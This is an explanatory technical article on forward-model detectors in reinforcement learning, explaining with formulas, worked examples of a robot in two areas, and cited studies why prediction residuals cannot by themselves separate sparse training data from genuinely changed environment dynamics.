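# Telling sparse training data from changed dynamics in forward-model detectors

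## How a forward model is used to detect a changed environment

A forward-model detector monitors a system that acts on its own, such as a walking robot or a program that plays a video game. Before deployment, engineers fit a model that predicts the result of each action. During deployment, the detector compares each prediction with what happens and raises an alarm when the gap is unusually large. A controller that learned under one set of conditions can behave unpredictably under another, for example after a joint wears out or when the floor becomes slippery. An operator who is warned in time can stop the machine or retrain it.

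### Agents, states and dynamics

Most of these detectors come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. At each time step, the agent picks an action and the environment moves from its current state to the next. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that researchers often use for tests, the state consists of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for the rate of turning, and one for each of the two legs, which equals 1 when that leg touches the ground. The agent can fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing.

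The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The dynamics, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability of each next state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The usual formalism, the Markov decision process, assumes that this probability depends only on the current state and action. One recorded step $(s, a, s')$ is a transition, and a run from start to finish is an episode.

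Visitation is how often a policy reaches each state-action pair. A policy partly determines its own visitation, since each action affects which states come next. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, treat this as the difference between this problem and image classification, where the classifier doesn't affect which images it is tested on. Coverage is how much training data lies at or near a given state-action pair. The data usually come from running the trained policy, so coverage is highest where that policy goes most often. For example, a competent lander descends upright, so its training data will include many upright states and almost none where the craft is upside down.

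### From recorded transitions to an alarm

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) also describe a recent and fully specified version of the detector in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They freeze a trained policy and run it in the unchanged environment to collect "clean" transitions. They keep four separate sets of episodes: 30 for fitting the model, 20 for learning how scores normally vary over an episode, 20 for setting the threshold and 20 for testing. A LunarLander episode lasts at most 500 steps in their set-up, so the model there learns from at most 15,000 transitions.

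The forward model is a small neural network $f$ that takes the current state and action and predicts the change in state. Fitting means adjusting the network until its predictions lie close to the recorded changes. The residual is the part of the next state that the model missed:

$$r_t = s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}, \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = s_t + f(s_t, a_t).$$

A detector needs one number per transition, its score. The simplest choice is the squared length of the residual,

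$$z_t = \lVert r_t \rVert^2 .$$

This treats every coordinate of the state alike, which is a drawback when some are much noisier than others. The negative log-likelihood corrects for that. Here the model gives a probability distribution $q(s' \mid s, a)$ over next states instead of a single guess, and the score is high when the observed state was improbable:

$$z_t = -\log q(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

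Mittag and colleagues treat the residuals as Gaussian with mean zero and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which they estimate from clean data. With $d$ coordinates the score becomes

$$z_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\, r_t^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} r_t + \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det \Sigma + \tfrac{d}{2} \log 2\pi .$$

Only the first term depends on the transition. It is a squared residual in units of the normal noise, so a small miss in a quiet coordinate can outweigh a large miss in a noisy one. (Some models output a separate $\Sigma$ for every state and action, and then the second term varies as well.)

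Next, the engineers set the threshold by scoring clean transitions that they held out of the fitting. A network matches its own training data more closely than new data, so a threshold based on training scores would be too low. Mittag and colleagues put the threshold $h$ at the 95th percentile of the held-out scores. About one clean step in twenty therefore reaches it, or roughly 25 steps in a full 500-step episode, as long as the deployed agent meets the same mix of transitions as in calibration. For one detector in their benchmark, they use the largest held-out score instead, which makes alarms on clean steps rare but causes the detector to miss smaller changes or catch them late.

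At deployment the rule is short: compute the score at each step and raise an alarm if $z_t \ge h$. Many detectors first pool the scores of several steps, since a single odd transition proves little. In the detector with the Gaussian score, the designers express each score as a distance from its clean average at that point in the episode, and then average the last 20 of these. An older device, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total

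$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + z_t - \nu - k),$$

where $\nu$ is the clean average and $k$ a small allowance. The total stays near zero while scores are ordinary and climbs when they stay high, so a long run of slightly large residuals can trigger an alarm that none of them would trigger alone.

### From prediction failure to world models

Danesh and Fern (2021) gave the approach much of its present form in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. They defined the task as detecting when the dynamics of a process differ from those in training, and they called their principle "anomaly detection by prediction failure". In each of seven simulated environments, they recorded 10,000 normal episodes and another 1,000 for each of eight faults, which began at a random moment. Four of the faults corrupted the sensors. The others changed the dynamics, through wind from the left or right, different gravity,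 or altered masses, lengths or engine powers. They kept the faults mild enough that the agent did not fall over or crash soon afterwards, because a crash is trivial to detect. They scored anomalies by the average absolute difference between predicted and actual observations, and used a CUSUM to turn the scores into an alarm.

Their main model predicted each observation from earlier observations, without the actions as input. Such a model learns the combined effect of the environment and the policy, so a new policy could worsen its predictions even if the environment had not changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) made the prediction depend on the action. Both detectors used an ensemble of several separately trained models.

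Some agents contain a forward model already. Model-based agents learn one, usually under the name "world model", so that the policy can practise on imagined transitions instead of costly real ones. Engineers normally discard it after training. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, left it running. The world model of their agent, DreamerV3, predicts the next 16 observations $x$, and the error is the average miss over that horizon:

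$$e_t = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert \hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i} \rvert, \qquad n = 16 .$$

Tripling the gear ratio of the elbow in a simulated robot arm raised the smoothed error from about 0.4 to about 1.0, with the clearest mismatch in the elbow's rotation speed. Hitting a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick produced a similar peak in the error.

In a follow-up, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) use the alarm to trigger retraining. The alarm goes off when the error in predicted observations or predicted rewards is more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean. The method detected weakened joints in a simulated walker and a simulated four-legged robot, as well as a model car's move from simulation to a real track. Socks on the car's rear wheels were harder to detect.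 The car slid in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the averaged observation error hardly changed, probably because averaging across all the variables hid a clear error in one of them, the turning speed.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, object to the hand-set threshold. Choosing it well takes some idea of how large future anomalies will be, and they want to catch changes that nobody anticipated. Their test uses quantities inside DreamerV2, an earlier agent of the same family. Its world model summarises the past in $h_t$ and encodes the current image $x_t$ in a variable $z_t$ (here an encoding, not a score). Write $h_0$ for an empty history, and KL for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies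 from another and is never negative. The detector stays silent as long as

$$\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0)] - \mathrm{KL}[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)] .$$

The left side measures surprise, which is how far the image moves the model from what it predicted from the history alone. The right side measures how much closer the image alone brings the model to the full encoding than no information does. In familiar surroundings, the history predicts well and the surprise is small. An image the model cannot recognize raises the left side and lowers the right, and a negative right side always triggers the alarm. Nobody has to choose a threshold, but the comparison still depends on how well the model learned the normal environment.

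Applied work also uses the basic method. The detector in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) scores a short window of recent observations and actions and reports a failure when the score exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

### Coverage gaps and dynamics shifts

All of these designs assume that the model predicts well wherever the environment is normal. The assumption can fail where the model had nothing to learn from. A coverage gap is a region with little or no training data whose dynamics have not changed. A dynamics shift is a difference between training and deployment in the rule itself:

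$$P_{\text{train}}(s' \mid s, a) \ne P_{\text{deploy}}(s' \mid s, a) \quad \text{for at least some } (s, a).$$

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) strictly distinguish poor data coverage from changed dynamics. If a policy chooses actions in poorly covered regions while the dynamics stay the same, they consider this a data-coverage problem, not direct evidence of a dynamics shift. For them, a shift is a change in the mechanism that generates the data, however unusual the data look. If the obstacles in a grid world move by one cell at every step, the agent sees a new arrangement each time, but no shift has occurred. A shift occurs when the obstacles start to move at random or two cells at a time.

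One of Domberg and Schildbach's LunarLander tests shows both an error from changed dynamics and an error from sparse training data. They pushed the craft with an unexpected force, and the world model's predictions diverged from what happened, then converged again over the following steps. By then, the craft was drifting far to the right, into a region barely covered by the training data, and the model wrongly predicted that it would disappear from the picture. Domberg and Schildbach want to keep a policy within familiar states, so both errors deserve an alarm for their purpose, but they add that a prediction error doesn't reveal its source. Similarly, while Zollicoffer and colleagues' world model was still learning a simple grid world, their test at first flagged every new observation as novel, even though the environment had not changed.

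The cause of an alarm matters when the alarm triggers a response. When Domberg and Schildbach retrain an agent, they leave out all transitions from before the alarm because the old dynamics may no longer hold. This is sensible after the dynamics change, but if the agent has only entered a region that the training data cover poorly, it discards data that are still correct.

Statistics has older terms for two kinds of change that affect models predicting an output $Y$ from an input $X$. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, while under concept shift $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates both with traffic lights, where the input is the number of vehicles in each lane. A change in traffic volume can produce covariate shift. Under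 concept shift, the same counts lead to different traffic over the next few minutes than they did before.

A forward model takes the pair $(s, a)$ as input and predicts $s'$, so a dynamics shift is a concept shift. A coverage gap causes prediction errors through covariate shift, when the model receives inputs during deployment from a region with no training data. Covariate shift can also be harmless. If a robot spends twice as long as before in a corridor that its training data covers well, its model will predict as accurately there as it did before.

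Usage of the term "covariate shift" varies. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, link it to "sensory" anomalies, which corrupt the agent's observations but leave the environment's dynamics unchanged. They call a change in the transition probabilities a "semantic" anomaly. A robot with working sensors in a room it has never visited faces neither anomaly, but its forward model may still fail badly.

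Missing training data also make concept shift mathematically difficult to measure. Its size depends on comparing the old $P(Y \mid X)$ with the new one at the inputs that now occur. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that this comparison is ill-defined when some of those inputs lie outside the range of the old ones. The old distribution leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ undetermined there, so the measured shift is arbitrary. Overlap, the condition that the state-action pairs seen at deployment were also seen in training, rules this out. A physical environment did have definite dynamics in the unvisited region, but the training transitions contain no record of them.

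### A robot in two areas

In a small example that can be calculated exactly, a robot moves through two areas, A and B. Its displacement in each step is the area's drift plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Its actions affect only how much time it spends in each area.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Training transitions | 10,000 | 0 |
| True drift per step | 0 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 | 1 |
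| Displacement the model predicts | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm | residual above 3 or below −3 | residual above 3 or below −3 |

In A the prediction is reliable because the average of 10,000 displacements has a standard error of 0.01. In B the model carries over what it learned in A. A real network could produce almost any value in a region without data, and this example uses 0 to keep the arithmetic simple.

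The threshold of 3 is at about the 99.7th percentile of the absolute residuals in A. Because the standard deviation is fixed at 1, the detector gives the same result with any of the basic scores. An absolute residual is above 3 exactly when the squared residual is above 9 and the negative log-likelihood is above 5.42. B is a coverage gap because its drift was already 3 while the engineers were recording in A. A dynamics shift would require the drift in one of the areas to change after training.

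## Why missing data and changed dynamics produce the same error

The robot's forward model predicts a displacement of 0 in area B, where the true drift has always been 3. If the drift in area A changed from 0 to 3 after training, the model would make the same error there, but only the error in A would come from a changed environment. The errors look alike because a residual is the sum of the model's original error and the effect of any change since training, and the two parts can't be recovered from the total alone.

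### The parts of a residual

Suppose for simplicity that the state is a single number. For one state-action pair, let $\mu_{\text{old}}$ be the average next state under the training dynamics, $\mu_{\text{new}}$ the average under the dynamics at deployment, and $\hat{s}$ the model's prediction. The observed next state is $\mu_{\text{new}}$ plus a noise term $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Adding and subtracting $\mu_{\text{old}}$ gives

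$$r = \varepsilon + b + \Delta, \qquad b = \mu_{\text{old}} - \hat{s}, \qquad \Delta = \mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}} .$$

Here $b$ is the model's error on the old dynamics, and $\Delta$ is the amount by which the dynamics changed. The noise is zero on average, so the expected squared residual is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] = \sigma^2 + (b + \Delta)^2 = \sigma^2 + b^2 + \Delta^2 + 2b\Delta .$$

In area A before any change, $b$ and $\Delta$ are both about 0 and the total is 1, all of it noise. In area B, $b$ is 3 and $\Delta$ is 0, which makes the total 10. (With several coordinates, $\sigma^2$ becomes the sum of the noise variances and the squares become squared lengths. A change in the noise level is a dynamics shift too, and it enters through $\sigma^2$.)

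The model error has several causes of its own. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, listed four sources of prediction error while designing a bonus that rewards a game-playing agent for reaching new states:

- The model saw too few similar examples in training.
- The outcome is random.
- The model lacks necessary information, or is too limited to fit the true function.
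- The optimisation failed to find the best model available.

Randomness corresponds to $\sigma^2$, and the other three sources contribute to $b$. The list has no entry for $\Delta$ because the rules of an Atari game don't change. Even so, Burda and colleagues observe that in practice the error mixes all four sources.

Mittag and colleagues call a large forward residual "ambiguous" for similar reasons. The transition may be anomalous, or it may only be hard to predict, for example because the action's effects are hard to learn. They added a second model that predicts the previous state from the next one, and scored each transition by comparing the two models' likelihoods. They hoped this would keep transitions that were hard to predict in both directions from standing out. Across six environments, the score's AUROC was not significantly higher than that of the forward model alone with the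 same calibration and smoothing. The forward model also raised its alarms sooner, and they recommend using it by itself.

### Identical residuals in the two-area example

In the unchanged area B, the displacement follows a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1, written $N(3,1)$. The model predicts 0, so the residual is also $N(3,1)$. In an area A whose drift has changed from 0 to 3, the displacement has the same distribution and the model also predicts 0, so the residual is again $N(3,1)$.

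Any score that a detector computes from these residuals therefore has the same distribution in both areas, so any alarm based on it is equally likely in both. With the threshold at 3, half of the steps in B and half of those in the changed A raise an alarm. Raising the threshold to 5 would reduce false alarms in B to 2.3% of steps, but the detector would then miss 97.7% of the steps in the changed A. If the steps in the changed A count as anomalous and those in B as normal, the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

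More observations make it more certain that the model is wrong, but they don't help identify why. The average of 20 residuals has mean 3 and variance 0.05 in both areas, and a CUSUM climbs at the same average rate in both. A detector that also used the robot's location could do better, because area A has 10,000 training transitions and area B has none.

Real models can show errors of similar size from both causes. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested a world model on a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They made the floor slippery, so that the block kept sliding when it would normally have stopped. The error in the block's predicted position rose by a factor of 2.79, and the residual in the model's internal representation by a factor of 2.08. In another test, they left the physics unchanged but gave the model unfamiliar sequences of actions,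 and the position error rose by a factor of 2.6. The position errors aren't strictly comparable, because the model predicted one step ahead on the slippery floor and ten steps ahead with the unfamiliar actions. But an operator who knew only that the error had grown by a factor of about two and a half could not tell which change had caused it.

### Why a model errs where data are thin

Thin data cause errors in two ways, through chance and through extrapolation. Chance matters when the model has a few samples to go on. If the engineers had recorded $n$ transitions in B and the model predicted their average, its error there would have variance $1/n$, and the expected squared residual would be

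$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] = 1 + \frac{1}{n} .$$

This is 2 with one transition and 1.25 with four. Even four transitions would cut the share of steps with an alarm from 50% to under 1%, provided the model treats B separately from A.

With no transitions from B, the model has to extrapolate, and its error there is a bias that more data from A will not reduce. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this for an example with two regions. A hidden fair coin determines every outcome in one region and has no influence in the other, where all the training data come from. A learner remains completely uncertain about the coin however many samples it collects from the training region, but one observation from the other region reveals it. Researchers usually call uncertainty from lack of knowledge "epistemic" and define it as the kind that more data removes. Young argues that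 the definition has to say where the data come from, and distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from uncertainty that only data from another source can reduce.

Young also works out the case where a small share $\eta$ of the training data comes from the unfamiliar region. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to $1/\eta$. If the robot's policy takes it into B once in 10,000 steps, a record of 10,000 transitions will contain about one from B.

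The source of the data also matters for world models trained on robot tasks. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared two training sets of the same size that differed only in coverage. Both contained the same 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 other episodes, which came from an early version of the policy in the broader set and from the final version in the narrower one. On held-out episodes, the model trained on the broader set predicted better on both tasks at all three prediction horizons.

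What a network predicts inside a gap depends on its construction. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is made of straight pieces joined at bends. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, describe what follows when the true rule $f$ is curved. A straight line drawn across a gap of width $h$ misses by up to about

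$$\frac{h^2 \max |f''|}{8},$$

where $f''$ is the second derivative, a measure of how sharply the rule curves. Doubling the gap therefore quadruples the worst error. In one of their tests, a network with 12 units learned the function $x^2$. When they raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of usable bends rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mainly served to put the bends in better places.

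Beyond the training data, a network has no data points to fit. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network soon become linear along any direction from the origin. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern for high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended towards a constant, often close to the best single guess made without seeing the input. Kang and colleagues trace this to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals and the network's fixed offsets dominate the output. With squared error, the best single guess is the average of the training targets. For the robot, that average is 0 because all 10,000 displacements come from A, and its model predicts 0 in B.

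The true dynamics in the gap have no influence on the network's prediction there, whether it continues a line or falls back on a constant. The prediction can still be right if the true dynamics happen to continue in the same way. If the drift in B had been 0, the same model with the same missing data would have predicted perfectly there. In some cases the physics makes this likely. A lander in free fall moves by an amount proportional to its velocity, and gravity changes its velocity equally at every step. Both rules are linear, and *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* finds that ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions well, so a model might remain accurate at heights missing from its training data. A small residual therefore doesn't prove that the training data covers the agent's current state.

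### Cases that test the distinction

The table applies the decomposition to six cases and adds area C. The robot visited area C often enough in training for the model to learn that the average drift there is 0, but the area's noise has a variance of 10.

| Case | Noise $\sigma^2$ | Model error $b$ | Change $\Delta$ | Expected squared residual | Steps with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unchanged | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3% |
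| B, unchanged | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| A, drift moves from 0 to 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 50% |
| B, drift moves from 3 to 0 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.3% |
| B, drift moves from 3 to 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 37 | 99.9% |
| C, unchanged but noisy | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 34% |

The model has no training data from region B. When the drift there changes from 3 to 0, the model's wrong prediction becomes correct and the alarms stop. When the drift changes from 3 to 6, nearly every step raises an alarm. But if the drift in B had been 6 from the beginning, the training data would have been the same, and so would everything the robot records at deployment. No detector could separate these two histories from the recorded transitions, even if it knew the robot's location. It would need outside knowledge, such as an old survey of B or a law of physics that fixes the drift.

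In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) explain why a model performs worse after deployment by dividing the rise in its average error into three parts. They attribute one part to familiar inputs that are hard to predict and have become more common, one to a changed relation between input and output, and one to inputs that were rare or absent in training. They measure the changed relation only on inputs that occur in both training and deployment.

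Suppose the robot trained only in A and now splits its time equally between A and B. If the drift in B is still 3, the average squared residual rises from 1 to 5.5, and the method attributes the whole rise of 4.5 to unseen inputs. If the drift in B has changed to 6, the rise is 18, and the method still attributes all of it to unseen inputs, even though the dynamics changed. If the robot instead stays in A and the drift there changes to 3, the method attributes the whole rise of 9 to a changed relation.

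A change in dynamics can push the agent into unfamiliar states. Suppose a wind raises the drift in A to 3 and blows the robot into B, which is sheltered from the wind. The residuals follow $N(3,1)$ before and after the crossing, so the detector's output does not show when the robot crosses. If false alarms are defined step by step, the alarms in A are correct and those in B are false, even though the robot would not be in B without the wind.

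If the wind also reaches B and adds 3 to the drift there, the expected squared residual is 37. Of this, 1 comes from noise, 9 from the model error, 9 from the change, and 18 from the cross term $2b\Delta$, which is present only when both causes act at once. Stopping the wind would lower the total by 27, and so would training the model on data from B in calm weather. These reductions add up to 54, but only 36 of the total comes from anything other than noise, so there is no unique way to divide the error between the two causes.

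The same problem arose, less clearly, when an unexpected force drove the lander into a region that the training data barely covered. Domberg and Schildbach also increased gravity by 50% for a simulated two-legged walker. The walker fell to its knees and kept tripping as it tried to stand, and the prediction error rose with each fall. The heavier gravity and the unusual postures could each explain the rise.

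**A noisy region.** Area C has plenty of data and has not changed, yet its expected squared residual is 10, the same as in B and in the changed A. The individual residuals do differ. In C they scatter around 0, while in the other two areas they scatter around 3, so the average of the signed residuals would set C apart. A detector that squares the residuals before averaging them loses this information. (Burda and colleagues describe the same trap for an agent that seeks out prediction errors, which may end up in front of a television showing static.)

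Calibration only partly corrects for noise. If C supplied 0.5% of the held-out steps, a threshold at the same percentile would rise from 3 to about 3.25, and about 30% of the steps in C would still raise an alarm. A model that predicts a separate noise level for each state could do much better, because C has enough data to estimate its noise level.

### When the state leaves something out

So far the robot's state has been its location. Suppose the drift in A changed from 0 to 3 because the floor, which was always dry during training, got wet. If the state is only the location, the dynamics of A have changed. But the engineers could have included the wetness of the floor, $w$, in the state. Then "A, dry" has a drift of 0 and "A, wet" has a drift of 3. Both were already true during training, so the dynamics haven't changed. "A, wet" is a coverage gap like B, because the robot has entered a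 state with no training data.

A formula shows how general this is. The dynamics without wetness are an average over the dynamics with it:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_w P(s' \mid s, a, w)\, P(w \mid s, a) .$$

If wet floors become more or less common, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ can change even though $P(s' \mid s, a, w)$, which also conditions on whether the floor is wet ($w$), stays the same. In older statistical terms, a covariate shift in the state that includes $w$ appears as a concept shift in the state that omits it.

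What counts as noise also depends on the variables used to describe the situation. If the floor had been wet on a tenth of the training steps and nobody had recorded it, the displacements in A would have had a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 1.81, and the extra variance would have looked like randomness. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the general point that the distinction between irreducible noise ("aleatoric" uncertainty) and lack of knowledge is not absolute, since adding a feature to the input can turn one into the other. Khan and Šiljak add that even a recorded variable can produce apparent randomness if the model doesn't use it. Their model received three successive images of the block, which showed how it was moving, but on the slippery floor its predictions were about as good when they removed all motion from the images.

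Researchers describe change over time either as changing rules or as fixed rules with a hidden state, sometimes for the same phenomenon. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) states that any source of change over time can be treated as an unobserved part of the state, which leaves an environment with fixed rules that the agent only partly observes. In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues call the two views complementary. They mostly let the environment's rules depend on time, but use the hidden-state view for methods that infer the agent's context. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) applies the hidden-state view with a model that infers a hidden "situation", such as slippery ice or firm ground, from recent transitions and uses it to adjust its predictions.

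The choice also affects how people classify failures. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety problems in world models, treats changed physical conditions as a failure of data coverage if the training data didn't include them. Under that rule the slippery floor is a coverage failure, whereas Khan and Šiljak treat it as a concept shift. The two groups agree about the facts but differ over what counts as part of the input.

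Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, offer a vocabulary that keeps the full state apart from what the agent observes of it. Their definitions compare a new situation with everything experienced so far:

- **World novelty** is a state of the world that differs sufficiently from every earlier one, whether or not the agent can observe the difference.
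- **Observation novelty** is a sufficient difference that remains after the sensors have reduced the world to an observation.
- **Agent novelty** occurs when the agent cannot match its input to any internal state it knows, or classifies the input as new.

They illustrate this with CartPole, a simulation in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The world state includes gravity, the masses, the length of the pole and the force of each push, so a stronger push gives the world state an unfamiliar value without changing any law. The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and rate of turning.

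Even within this larger state, Boult and colleagues make a distinction much like the one between a coverage gap and a dynamics shift. To measure how far two worlds differ, they set the observed variables to the same values in both, apply the same action and compare the next observations. The difference is always zero within the same CartPole world, however unusual the cart's position, but positive if the push force changes. In effect, this separates the variables that normally vary from those that define the world.

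Combinations of the three kinds cover a detector's mistakes. If the robot's detector treats the unchanged B as new, this is a "faux novelty", because the agent reports a novelty that isn't in the world. If A changes and the detector raises no alarm, the change is an "ignored novelty". A change that doesn't affect the observations is "imperceptible", such as a change to a hidden second cart that never affects the first. All of these labels depend on the chosen measure of difference, its threshold, and the agent's past experience. By contrast, *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) defines novelty by the environment alone, so agents with different histories can face the same novelty.

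The wet floor shows that "the dynamics changed" is an incomplete statement until someone specifies the state. The distinction still isn't arbitrary in practice, because a deployed model has a fixed list of inputs, and those inputs either still lead to the same distribution of outcomes or they don't. Enlarging the state doesn't remove the question. If the state included the date and time, no state would ever occur twice, so every step at deployment would be an unvisited state and no change would ever count as a change in dynamics. That description is useless for a detector. Engineers also can't add a variable they haven't thought of. Khan and Šiljak expect that training on floors with varied friction would probably solve the problem for friction, but training doesn't teach a model about anything that stayed constant, and the next change may involve one of those things.

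The example also shows how keeping the old data affects retraining in each case. Suppose the engineers collect another 10,000 transitions in B and add them to the original data from A. Location is an input to the model, so the retrained model can correctly predict 0 in A and 3 in B. Suppose instead that they collect 10,000 transitions on the wet floor of A and add those. The model has no input for wetness, so the best it can do is predict 1.5 everywhere in A. It is then wrong by 1.5 on both dry and wet floors, and its expected squared residual is 3.25 when it could have been 1. To avoid this error, the engineers can discard the old data, install a sensor that measures wetness, or have the model try to infer wetness from recent transitions.

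Similarly, in research on human learning, *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* distinguishes randomness that would remain after the best possible learning, uncertainty from incomplete learning, and the chance that the environment has suddenly changed. A learner should respond to incomplete learning by learning more, and to a sudden change by forgetting part of what it learned before. *Learning to Represent a Multi-Context Environment* argues that a prediction error is evidence of a new context only when the learner already had good reason to trust its model. *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) warns that a robot that updates its model while it works can reject informative observations or distort the model if it treats limited data and hidden conditions alike, and says that distinguishing them "remains difficult".

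## What evidence can tell the two apart

A residual compares an outcome with a prediction, so it always includes the model's own error. Comparing new outcomes with old ones from the same state and action avoids this. The old transition has the residual $\varepsilon_{\text{old}} + b$ and the new one has $\varepsilon_{\text{new}} + b + \Delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise, $b$ is the model's error and $\Delta$ is the change in dynamics. Subtracting the old residual from the new one cancels $b$ and leaves $\Delta$ plus noise. The main difficulty is that this only works for states and actions the agent has tried in both periods.

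### Independence from the period

Give every recorded transition a label $D$, which is 0 for training and 1 for deployment. The dynamics are unchanged if the label adds no information about the next state for someone who already knows the state and the action:

$$s' \perp D \mid (s,a) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(s' \mid s,a,D=0) = P(s' \mid s,a,D=1).$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and statisticians call the whole statement conditional independence. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) covers how to test it with one sample from each period.

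The condition allows visitation to differ between the periods, but an ordinary two-sample test on whole transitions $(s,a,s')$ may reject only because the inputs have a different distribution, as Zhu and Zhao (2026) point out in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*. It would raise an alarm as soon as the robot spent much time in area B, where nothing has changed. Classifiers and sequential tests called martingales can both make the conditional comparison, but they need the same evidence.

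### Why old visits are necessary

Both Lee and colleagues and Zhu and Zhao assume overlap. In their version, any region that has a positive probability in one period must have a positive probability in the other. The two-area example shows how much data the comparison needs in practice. Suppose the robot visited an area $n$ times in training and $k$ times since, and the noise still has standard deviation 1. The difference between the new and the old average displacement then has standard deviation

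$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{k}} .$$

The table divides a change of size 3 by this number, which gives the size of the change in standard deviations.

| Old visits | 1 new visit | 20 new visits | Unlimited new visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no test | no test | no test |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 13.4 | 300 |

Suppose the alarm goes off when the averages differ by more than 3 standard deviations. With unlimited new visits, the detector catches the change about half the time if it has one old visit and 99.9% of the time if it has four. If the single old displacement was 1 too high, every later comparison is wrong by 1, no matter how many new visits the robot makes. With no old visits, the detector has no old average to compare with the new one, however much new data the robot collects.

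The precision of the comparison (one divided by its variance) is $nk/(n+k)$, which is never larger than the smaller of $n$ and $k$. Cai and colleagues use an expression of the same form to choose the inputs on which they compare two periods. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of an input $x$ in training and deployment, they give it a weight proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)} .$$

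Suppose one training transition in 10,000 came from B, and the robot now spends half its time there. B then receives only about 0.03% of the weight in this comparison, so a finding of "no change" would be about A.

### When no state repeats exactly

The robot's state has had only two values so far, so repeats were easy to find. Real positions and speeds vary continuously, so a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this makes the testing problem impossible without further assumptions.

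Shah and Peters prove that if a test keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below some level, say 5%, for every distribution that satisfies conditional independence, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given violation. It therefore does no better than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time. The result holds at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded. It assumes independent samples and a continuous conditioning variable, which here is the state and action. They remark that the result covers the comparison of two conditional distributions. In their setting, the period label is drawn at random for each sample, and Lee and colleagues extend the proof to two samples of fixed size.

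The proof encodes one variable in the distant digits of another. For the robot, suppose the drift in A really has changed from 0 to 3, and some test detects it. Now suppose instead that the environment never changes, and the drift is 0 when the ninth decimal of the robot's position is even and 3 when it is odd. By coincidence, that digit was almost always even in training and is almost always odd at deployment. The recorded data look the same as after the real change, to within a billionth of a unit, so the test raises a false alarm.

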